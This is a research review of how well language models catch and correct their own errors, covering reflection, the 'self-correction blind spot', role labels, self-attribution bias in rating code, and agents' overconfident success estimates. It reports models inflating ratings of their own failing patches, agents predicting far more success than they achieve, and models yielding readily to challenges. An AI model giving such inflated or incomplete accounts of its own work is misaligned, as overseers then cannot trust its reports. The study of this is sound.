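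d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found the same pattern in DeepSeek-R1, but the model got only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems right in their tests. A later version got 98.4% in the study by Kang and colleagues, so the test conditions may have held the model back.

They then made the smallest model reconsider after each attempt by querying it again and adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% in maths and from 9.7% to 10.2% on crosswords, but stayed near zero on Rush Hour.

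The forced reconsideration is a requested re-check, so it is weak evidence about whether models correct themselves unprompted. The gain in maths also doesn't show that models are good at telling their wrong answers from their right ones. The second attempt fixed about 23% of the wrong answers (50,574) and spoiled about 23% of the right ones (23,500). At those rates, reconsidering helps only a model whose initial accuracy is below about 51%. The effect was larger where the model had been most uncertain, so a developer could limit the prompt to reconsider to those cases.

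### Repeating the same kind of failure

Maths problems have one right answer, and a model that has the wrong one can sometimes tell by substituting it back into the question. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, a task with many acceptable answers but strict rules. The models had to supply trick questions for a psychological test. Each question had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and it couldn't come from the existing test. The best-known question on that test asks the price of a ball when a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

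Three language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of them objected. The original model then learned which questions had failed, explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again. This gave it more help than a model gets inside its own chain of thought. The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%, but 85.4% of the failed retries broke the same kind of rule as before.

That figure is less bad than it sounds, because most failures were of a few kinds. If the failures had been drawn at random from the same mix, 74.7% would still have matched.

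The improvement depended on the task. When the models had to find existing trick questions, 29% of first attempts passed, and retries fixed about 44% of the failures. When they had to invent new ones, 17% of first attempts passed and retries fixed only 13% of the failures, so reflection did no better than a fresh attempt would have. Models marketed for their reasoning improved no more than the others.

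In one case, o4-mini proposed a well-known riddle about lily pads, wrongly stating that it was not part of the test. After reflecting, it proposed the riddle again with the same justification. The model had been given the relevant rule and mentioned it, but never corrected the false claim that made the riddle seem acceptable.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar repetition in maths. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after reaching an answer, it corrected only five wrong answers, all by changing their format. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and made three right answers wrong. Most checks only repeated the earlier reasoning.

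The researchers then took 62 of these uncorrected failures, cut the text off after the first wrong answer, and prompted the models to look for the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change their strategy. The models corrected 43 of them. So they could solve most of these problems, but their usual way of checking hadn't corrected the errors. As in Li's tests, every case started with a wrong answer, so we don't know how often the prompt would make a model change a right answer to a wrong one.

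A model that is told about an error can also change its wording without correcting the error. Jiang and colleagues inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's reasoning that pointed out early mistakes. While the model was working on its first solution, it properly corrected the mistake 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the same error in 64.2% of cases, and it changed nothing in another 31.1%.

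### Backtracking before the first answer

Many researchers credit the high accuracy of reasoning models to their ability to notice mistakes and backtrack. The figures from Kang and colleagues don't refute this, because they count everything before the first candidate answer as part of the first try. If a model writes 5 × 16 = 96, corrects it to 80 and then gives 60, the study records a right first answer and no correction. Between 52% and 83% of the models' tokens came before the first candidate answer, so many such corrections could have gone uncounted. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by categorizing reflection on intermediate steps separately from reflection after an answer.

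Some backtracking seems to reflect real uncertainty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity partway through the chain of thought. On easier questions that mainly test recall, the classifiers could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, although the model went on weighing the options in writing. On hard science questions, the answer became predictable only gradually as the model reasoned.

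Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations appeared in 4.5% of steps when the classifier was not confident throughout, compared with 2.0% when it was. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 strongly favoured the output that a line of code would produce in Python 2. It then identified the question as being about Python 3, and both its written answer and the classifier's prediction changed. But Boppana and colleagues found that neither written reconsiderations nor internal shifts consistently came first, so they couldn't show that the writing caused the shifts.

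Reasoning training may also make models better at recovering from a bad step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in solutions that a model had got right and made it continue from there. Gemma 2 9B, which is not a reasoning model, went on to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The altered step led to wrong answers less often in a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, although the two models differ in other ways too. When Gemma recovered on school maths, it almost always did so without mentioning the error, and it openly corrected the altered step in only 1.6% of cases.

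Backtracking therefore probably contributes to reasoning models' accuracy, mostly before they settle on an answer. How much it contributes is unclear, since the same gains could come from making fewer initial mistakes. After a model writes down an answer, further checking fixes a minority of its errors and mostly repeats what it has already written.

These findings come mainly from open models, whose full chains of thought researchers can read. Newer models may do better. Chen, Wu and colleagues report that MiniMax-M2 monitored its own reasoning more effectively than DeepSeek-R1 did.

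The closest evidence for leading commercial models comes from planted errors. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a school maths solution containing one false calculation and asked them to finish it. Across 100 problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did as well as when the start was correct. GPT-5.2 dropped from 99% to 92%, and the small Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. All of these models are now at least a generation old, and the errors were blatant. The errors also came from the prompt rather than the models' own reasoning, though reasoning models judge their own errors only slightly differently from errors from other sources.

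Some corrections were more explicit than others. Given the false step 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash called it a typo and replaced 89 with 33. Mistral Large wrote that it would "correct any mistakes" and also used 33, but did not identify the wrong step.

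## Why a model judges the same error differently when it is its own

A model may fail to correct an error because it doesn't know better, or because something keeps it from using what it knows. Researchers can tell which by keeping the wrong claim the same and changing only who appears to have written it. If the model corrects the claim in a user's message but not in its own, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge.

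A model's "own" text is any text with the assistant label, so researchers can easily present the same error as the model's or the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives a very simple example, in which the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the supplied answer is 3. When "The answer is 3" was in the assistant message, the model added nothing and ended its reply. When the same words were in the user's message, it explained that the answer is 2 and suggested using a calculator or counting blocks.

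### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it with a ratio:

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's message) / P(right answer | same error in the user's message)

Suppose a model receives 100 flawed solutions. It reaches the right answer in 88 cases when the solutions appear in the user's message, but in only 18 when they appear in its own. Its blind spot is 1 − 18/88, or about 80%. The blind spot is zero if the model recovers equally often in both cases, and negative if it recovers more often when the errors appear in its own message.

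The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even in a model that corrects very few errors. On a set of hard maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it recovered from only 18% of the errors even when they came from the user. On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot of 57%, but whether an error was labelled as the user's or its own made a much bigger difference. It recovered from 99.7% of the user's errors and 42.7% of its own.

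The main test covered 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering. The easiest set had 286 wrong answers to questions such as which letter comes after A. The next had 1,313 school maths solutions in which GPT-4.1 had planted a mistake. The hardest had 448 solutions with real mistakes made by a language model that wasn't being tested. One of these solutions counted the ways to seat a committee around a table with each party together, and allowed 60 orders for five Democrats in a row instead of 120.

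The table gives average accuracy across the 14 models and the blind spot calculated from it. The last column gives the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's message.

| Errors | Right answers, error in user's message | Right answers, error in model's message | Blind spot | Right answers, model's message plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% | 95.7% |
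| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% | 50.4% |

Tsui reports an average blind spot of 64.5% across the models. Difficulty can't be the main cause, since some models did worst on questions a small child could answer. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from only 0.4% of the trivial errors presented as its own, or about one in 286.

However, the comparison changes the answer's position in the conversation as well as its label. A user message containing a question and a doubtful answer looks like a request to check the answer, and the model begins a new reply to it. An assistant message ending in "The answer is 3" looks finished, so stopping there is natural. Tsui acknowledges that label and position always changed together, and therefore makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

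### Why one word helps

Adding "Wait" cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, although the word contains no information about the error. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models evidently could correct most of these errors but hadn't begun to.

Tsui traces this to the examples that companies and researchers use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. People who write these examples usually submit a polished answer, without a mistake and its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hold on" in several public training sets. The median example contained none in the ordinary sets, compared with 30 and 170 in two sets written by reasoning models. The count is crude, because "But" and "However" often don't signal a correction, but that doesn't explain so large a difference.

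To test the idea, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of a reasoning model's work. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average, even though two of the three tests were about maths and fewer than 2% of the examples were. On school maths, the model's recovery rate from errors labelled as its own rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its recovery rate from users' errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also reduced the measured blind spot. If that rate had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would still have fallen from 97% to 44%.

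In another test, Tsui changed the model's internal activity and left the text alone. Tsui subtracted the activity for an error in a user's message from the activity for the same error in the model's message, then averaged the differences over many errors to get a direction that represents the role. Tsui then pushed the activity towards the "user" end of that direction while the model processed an error labelled as its own. On school maths, Llama's recovery rate rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random push of the same size left it at 1.9%, and a push the opposite way reduced it to zero. A similar push towards the "user" end raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 19.0% to 31.4%.

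So the model's internal record of whose message it is reading affects whether it corrects an error. But the push closed only part of the gap, since Llama recovered from 65.2% of the errors when they really were in the user's message. "Wait" barely moved the activity along this direction, so it must work mostly in another way. Tsui suspects that models have learned from ordinary text that second thoughts tend to follow such words. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) models the blind spot mathematically, through the way an error propagates from step to step inside the network.

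Every item in Tsui's test contained an error, so the test measured gains in the correction rate but not how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The small model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro prompted with a similar "Wait" changed right maths answers to wrong ones at about the same rate as it fixed wrong ones.

### Planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones

The 64.5% figure describes errors that someone else put into the model's message. Tsui also collected natural errors, which three small Qwen and Llama models had made and left uncorrected in maths and factual answers. The blind-spot formula is useless for these errors because the models had corrected none of them in their own text, so the formula would give 100% if a model caught even one in a user's message.

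Tsui instead showed each model its own natural errors as if they came from the user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors, so attributing the errors to the user didn't help in the great majority of cases. The comparable figure for planted errors in school maths is 88.1%, the share that models corrected in users' messages, rather than the 64.5% blind spot.

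Some of the maths problems were at olympiad level, and leaving out the hardest sets raised the share to between 10.5% and 12.5%. Tsui treats the original range as a minimum for the errors that the models were capable of catching. That minimum may be slightly too high, because a model that is given a problem again might happen to get it right on the second attempt without identifying the error in the first.

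A planted error is usually one the model would not have made, so it conflicts with what the model would compute itself. A natural error arises where the model's own computation goes wrong, and a check may go wrong in the same place. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, and planted mistakes in a fifth of the worked solutions. After each mistake, the solution continued with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

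The researchers then cut off solutions right after an error and let the trained models continue. On Sudoku, the Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors made by a twin model that had trained on clean solutions. A Gemma model's recognition rate on multiplication fell from 83% to 20%. Qwen2.5 still recognised 78% of the twin's errors on multiplication, but it corrected only 40% of them. In a quarter of the cases where it failed, it repeated the original error.

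The planted errors were realistic. For multiplication, the program that produced them could reproduce at least 95% of the twins' actual errors word for word within 10,000 tries. But it couldn't reproduce which problems each error tended to occur in. A missed carry is easy for the model to spot in a problem it would have got right, but much harder in the kind of problem where it tends to miss the carry itself.

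### Moving a claim into another role

Tsui counted a recovery whenever the final answer was right, whether or not the model mentioned the error. Chen and colleagues scored correct answers and mentions of the error separately, and found that models told to audit their reasoning often repaired a planted error without naming it. The researchers then added an exact copy of the wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a different role (a user message, a calculator's output or a system message marked "memory") and gave the same instruction.

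The table shows how often some of the models explicitly rejected the claim. Each row covers 30 problems. In the logic puzzles, the claim put two items in the wrong order.

| Model and task | In its own reasoning only | Copy in a user message | Copy as calculator output | Copy marked as memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | 60.0% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
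| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0.0% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one outside role produced a significant increase, and the best role in each added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine of the 10 increases remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the other two combinations, the models already named most of the errors without help.

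Chen and colleagues also placed a second copy of the claim inside the model's own reasoning, to test whether a copy attracts attention wherever it appears. Qwen2.5-72B then named the error in 23.3% of cases, not significantly more than the original 16.7%. Setting the copy apart with brackets, a short prefix or a meaningless tag, without giving it a role, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%.

Chen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gain to the role label, but their own controls suggest that the label's wording matters more. When they replaced "memory" in the system message with the made-up word "xqzy", the rate was only 30.0%, no better than with brackets. With "retrieved", it was 63.3%. In this setting, the system role alone seems to have added nothing, and most of the gain seems to have come from a word that suggested a plausible source. The rate for a user message (43.3%)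 was also close to the rate for a tag with no role (40.0%). They ran these controls only with Qwen2.5-72B on maths problems, so roles may matter more for other models or for logic problems.

Even when the instruction warned that intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, Qwen2.5-72B recalculated the answer without naming any of the errors in its earlier steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but haven't learned to treat it as a separate thing that they can point to and reject.

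Naming more errors did not lead to more correct answers. Llama-3.3-70B went from naming none of the errors to 86.7% of them when the copy was marked as memory, while its final accuracy fell from 70.0% to 56.7%. None of the changes in final accuracy for the two large open-weight models was statistically significant, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate gain or loss. The reader does benefit, by learning that an earlier number was wrong.

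This is compatible with Tsui's finding that the label makes a large difference to final answers, because the two experiments prompted the model differently. Tsui did not ask the model to check an error in its own message, so it often carried on or stopped. Chen and colleagues asked for an audit every time, which was usually enough to make the model recalculate. The label therefore seems to affect whether a model starts checking unprompted and, once it is checking, whether it reports what it finds.

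Models are also far more easily misled by errors labelled as their own. On maths problems it had originally solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted wrong claim as its final answer 83.3% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% when it was in an outside role. But an instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the outside-role rate to 70%.

As with "Wait", the test of correction included only wrong claims. Chen and colleagues note that they haven't measured how often a model would reject a correct step moved into another role. Without that measurement, the gains could mean that the model is better at telling correct steps from wrong ones, or just that it is more willing to object to what other people say.

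### Keeping an answer because it is visible

*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes what psychologists call "choice-supportive bias", people's tendency to attribute good qualities to the options they chose. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues looked for a similar bias in models by hiding a model's answer from it, which isn't possible with a person who remembers choosing.

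Researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for each city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message described advice from another model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no view, and asked for a final answer. The researchers sometimes left Gemma's first answer in the conversation and sometimes replaced it with "xx". Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

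The cases with no advice isolate the effect of seeing the answer. Gemma never changed a visible answer in those cases, and its confidence in them was on average 21 percentage points too high. When the answer was hidden, its average confidence was almost exactly right. GPT-4o changed 0.7% of its visible answers and 35.2% of its hidden ones.

Changing answers more often isn't necessarily better. With the answer hidden, the model was answering afresh with some randomness, and many of its changes may have been from right to wrong. A simpler test better measures whether the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes swapped its answer for the wrong one. It changed the wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own answers, which were all correct, 8.8% of the time. So it wasn't blindly copying what it saw, but it still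 kept about a quarter of the wrong answers to a question it could always answer correctly.

Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

The model should therefore keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Gemma gave supporting advice only about 1.1 times the correct weight.

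The same model can therefore be both too stubborn and too easily swayed. Gemma accepted opposing advice in 85.0% of cases when its own answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible, so seeing the answer partly offset its oversensitivity to disagreement. GPT-4o's rates were 87.9% and 83.8%, so seeing its answer had little effect. This fits with how readily models give way to users who challenge their answers.

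### Rating code the model has just written

The experiments by Tsui and by Chen and colleagues used only errors, so they couldn't measure how well a model separates good work from bad. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this on real software problems. A model wrote a patch, a code change meant to fix the problem, and rated how likely the patch was to be correct. The software's own tests then showed whether it worked.

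For the baseline, the researchers pasted each patch into a user message in a new conversation and had the model that wrote it rate it, without saying who had written it. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning the model rated a working patch above a failing one in about 99 of 100 pairs. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The share of pairs in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%.

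Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. The model's ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so it became worse at telling them apart. If all the ratings had risen equally, a developer could have compensated by requiring a higher score.

The baseline matters because another comparison in the paper, in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, mixes the effect of the label with the difference between the two raters. The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 doesn't have that problem. The baseline ratings changed little when the researchers asked the model to judge fairly or told it that another model had written the patch.

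An AUROC of 0.99 is surprisingly high, though. A model that could judge its patches this well could write several and submit the one it rated highest, and would then rarely fail on a problem it could solve at all. The result also seems at odds with Tsui's, whose models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of natural errors, but those models were much smaller and had to reach the right answer, whereas a rater only has to give the failing patch a lower score. If the result holds for other code, strong models can recognise many of their natural errors, but lose part of that ability when the work is presented as their own.

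### Whether authorship matters or only position

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's bias toward keeping a visible answer depended on who it was told had written the answer. When told that another model had written it, Gemma changed its answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, so the bias disappeared. Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship had little effect in a different task, in which models rated the security risk of code. Telling a model that it had written the code in a user message typically moved its rating by less than half a point out of 10.

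These results are compatible because the two groups made opposite changes. Kumaran and colleagues put an answer in the model's own message and told the model it hadn't written it. Khullar and colleagues put code in a user's message and told the model it had written it. Apparently, denying authorship can cancel the effect of text appearing in the model's own message, but claiming authorship can't produce that effect when the text appears elsewhere. The tasks and models also differed, so confirming this would require running both tests on the same model.

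Actual authorship also seems to matter. In the code-correctness task, Khullar and colleagues had models rate patches by various models, placed either in a user message or in the rater's own previous message. Moving a patch into the rater's own message raised its rating most when the rater had actually written it. Shared misconceptions don't explain this, since the same model rated the same patch in both places. The rater may respond to the style of its own work, or a patch in an unfamiliar style may look less like something it wrote.

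The evidence on whether models can recognise their own writing is mixed. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, reports that chatbot models can recognise their own output from a sentence or two, without the conversation it came from. But in *Represented but misread* (2026), four models judged whether a person or an AI had written each message, and none correctly labelled more than 16% of the AI-written ones. The two models that had written those messages identified at most 7% and 14% of their own as AI-written.

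A text's position in the conversation has a clearer effect. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of 25 open-weight models when the same texts appeared in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 of them, the activity for the assistant version was distinct from that for the other two, even though the model hadn't necessarily written the text. When asked who wrote a message, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" (the model) a probability of 77% for texts in the assistant role and at most 7% for texts in the other roles.

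Seven of the 25 models could tell which messages were in their own role, and all seven had the internal mark. When the researchers overwrote the mark in six of these models, the models stopped identifying the messages as their own, while their answers to unrelated questions stayed at least 93% correct. The experiment tested recognition, not correction, so it doesn't show that the mark causes the blind spot. Twelve models showed neither the mark nor the ability to recognise their own messages, which suggests that the size of any such effect will vary considerably between models.

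If position is the main cause, a simple remedy is to have the model review its work in a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this and predicts that it will avoid the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

In Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors presented as its own, averaged over the three sets of errors. With reasoning, it recovered from 89.4%. Adding "Wait" while reasoning was off raised the rate to 79.3%, so much of the benefit comes from starting to re-examine the error.

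Some models were exceptions. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, had almost no blind spot on the harder maths problems but a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named every error without help. Qwen3-30B, which also used reasoning, named 53.3% of errors in its own reasoning and 83.3% when a copy of that reasoning was marked as memory. Putting the copy in a user message made no real difference.

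Reasoning helped less when the model had to stand by a choice or rate its own work. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of its visible answers about latitudes and 42.6% of its hidden ones, a larger gap than Gemma's. In the security task, Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason and found no consistent change in the bias. In Li and colleagues' study, models without the internal mark still couldn't recognise their own messages, even with reasoning.

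The type of task may explain much of this. A reasoning model that finds 5 × 16 = 96 in its own text can multiply again and get a different number. It can't recalculate the latitude of Ban Pa Sak, so the visible answer remains one of the few pieces of evidence it has. Similarly, no single calculation would show that a security rating is wrong.

A blind spot near zero shows only that a model does about equally well with planted errors under either label. The model may still miss its own natural errors. In the study by Kang and colleagues, reflection raised reasoning models' accuracy only slightly, and the errors that remained were natural ones. If a model would have missed those errors in anyone's work, a blind spot doesn't explain why it missed them in its own.

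## Tasks, prompts and outside evidence that help a model find its errors

A model that would miss an error even in someone else's work needs either an easier way to check its answer or information it didn't have when it answered. Some tasks have answers that are easy to check. For others, a user can break the question into parts, point to the faulty step, or provide outside evidence such as a test result.

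### Tasks where checking is easier than solving

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. The solver gets a list of conditions, such as "A or not B" and "B or C", and has to set each letter to true or false so that every condition holds. With 20 letters there are more than a million combinations, but checking one takes a single pass down the list.

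Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models solve SAT problems and then revisit their answers without outside help. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, because it corrected wrong answers on 32.5% of all the items and replaced right answers with wrong ones on only 2.1%. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers on 12.75% of the items and introduced errors on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

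Those percentages are shares of all items, so they depend on how many answers were initially right. The table converts some of the results into correction and damage rates. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) consists of expert-level questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correction rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
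| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE multiple choice | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |

DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy on HLE rose by a statistically significant amount, even though the model abandoned 63% of its right answers and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to lose. On SAT, by contrast, all five models distinguished well between their right and wrong answers, keeping at least 93% of the right ones and correcting about half or more of the wrong ones.

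The results are hard to compare across tests because the prompts differed. For SAT, the researchers only asked the models to revisit their answers, but for BBEH and HLE they first asked for a written critique, which may itself encourage changes. A comparison within BBEH avoids this problem. Two other models rated how easy it is to check an answer in each BBEH sub-task, and self-correction tended to help more where the ratings were higher (correlation 0.65). Sub-tasks such as recommending films, which scored low for both checking and reasoning, showed little gain or a loss.

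A fixed list of options doesn't by itself make checking safe or effective. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six mostly small models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, with up to five rounds of revision. The models rarely changed their multiple-choice answers, so they kept the right ones and most of the wrong ones. In the open-ended form, early rounds corrected many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. The models that Stav and colleagues tested changed their multiple-choice answers much more readily.

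A problem that is easy for a computer program to check can still defeat a language model. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it in a separate query, and try again with its own criticism in view. This continued until GPT-4 approved a solution or ran out of rounds. The four tasks, with 100 problems each, were these:

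- **Game of 24:** combining four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Accuracy fell from 5% to 3%.
- **Graph colouring:** colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Accuracy fell from 16% to 2%.
- **Blocksworld:** planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Accuracy rose from 40% to 55%.
- **Mystery Blocksworld:** the same planning problems with the actions renamed to disguise them. Accuracy fell from 4% to 0%.

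A few lines of code can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection in turn. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that didn't exist. It also rejected 93.5% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished correct colourings from wrong ones. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Newer models may check better than GPT-4 did, which would explain why the SAT results differ so much. The procedures also differed. GPT-4 had up to 15 chances to reject a right answer, whereas Stav and colleagues allowed one revision.

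### Checking a claim without sight of the draft

Even when a whole answer is hard to check, its parts may be easy to check. In one example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago.

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) developed a procedure in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. When Llama 65B listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names in its drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly. Recalling where one person was born is easier than naming several people born in the same city.

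The answers to the check questions may repeat the draft's mistakes if the draft is still in the model's context. The researchers therefore compared several versions of the procedure on short biographies and scored the biographies with an automated fact-checker.

| Version | Claims supported | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
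| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Separate answers, then an explicit comparison with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 percentage points, and the explicit comparison added another 7.7. A model can therefore have both a false claim and the correct fact in its context and still miss the conflict unless a prompt asks it to compare them.

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 9.3 supported and 7.3 unsupported claims in an average draft, and 8.8 and 3.5 after the full procedure. The procedure therefore removed about half of the unsupported claims, but also an average of half a supported claim per draft. The trade-off was less favourable on the lists of names, where the version that worked best cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 but also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

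Open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?" also worked better than yes-or-no questions such as "Was Clinton born in New York?" On a harder set of lists, when the model answered the questions separately, open questions produced lists that were 22% correct, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim put to it in yes-or-no form, whether or not it was true. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) uses the same separation to prepare training examples, by having the model answer a check question without seeing its first answer.

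A simpler way to hide the earlier work is to open a new conversation. *Cross-Context Review* tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. A review in a new session found 27.1% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28.3%. The new session raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could be due to chance. The paper's first version had reported a clear advantage for the new session, which disappeared after the author excluded a run with unverifiable records and averaged the rest.

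A second review in the original session did worse than a review in a new session, largely because it produced more false alarms. The main result, though, is that each kind of review missed more than 70% of the errors. Because the errors were planted, the experiment also doesn't measure how well a model finds its own mistakes in a new session.

A reviewer who sees only the finished document can't know what it was supposed to contain. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) tested reviews of 47 software designs, each of which left out three decisions made in an earlier conversation. Compared with a reviewer that saw only the document, a fresh reviewer that also received the conversation found about one more of the three omissions per document and about the same number of defects visible in the document itself. Hiding the earlier work may help a model check a claim, but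 it makes a missing requirement harder to find.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Users increasingly give whole jobs to AI agents, which are models that work in many steps, using tools to read files, edit them and run programs. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could predict their own success on 100 real software problems.

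For each problem, one agent wrote a patch and three others, running on the same model, estimated the chance of success. The first gave its estimate before the work began and could read the problem and the existing code. The second reviewed the finished patch. The third also saw the patch but was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate. None of these agents could run the tests.

| Model | Problems solved | Predicted before the work | Predicted on review | Predicted after looking for bugs |
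|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was far too high. Gemini solved 22% of the problems but predicted a 77% success rate on review. Looking for bugs brought all three models' estimates closest to the truth, but they were still 20 to 40 percentage points too high.

Estimates can become more accurate on average without becoming more useful for identifying the failures. Subtracting 38 points from every GPT estimate, for example, would correct the average but leave the ranking of the patches unchanged. AUROC measures the quality of that ranking, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

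| Model | Before the work | On review | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

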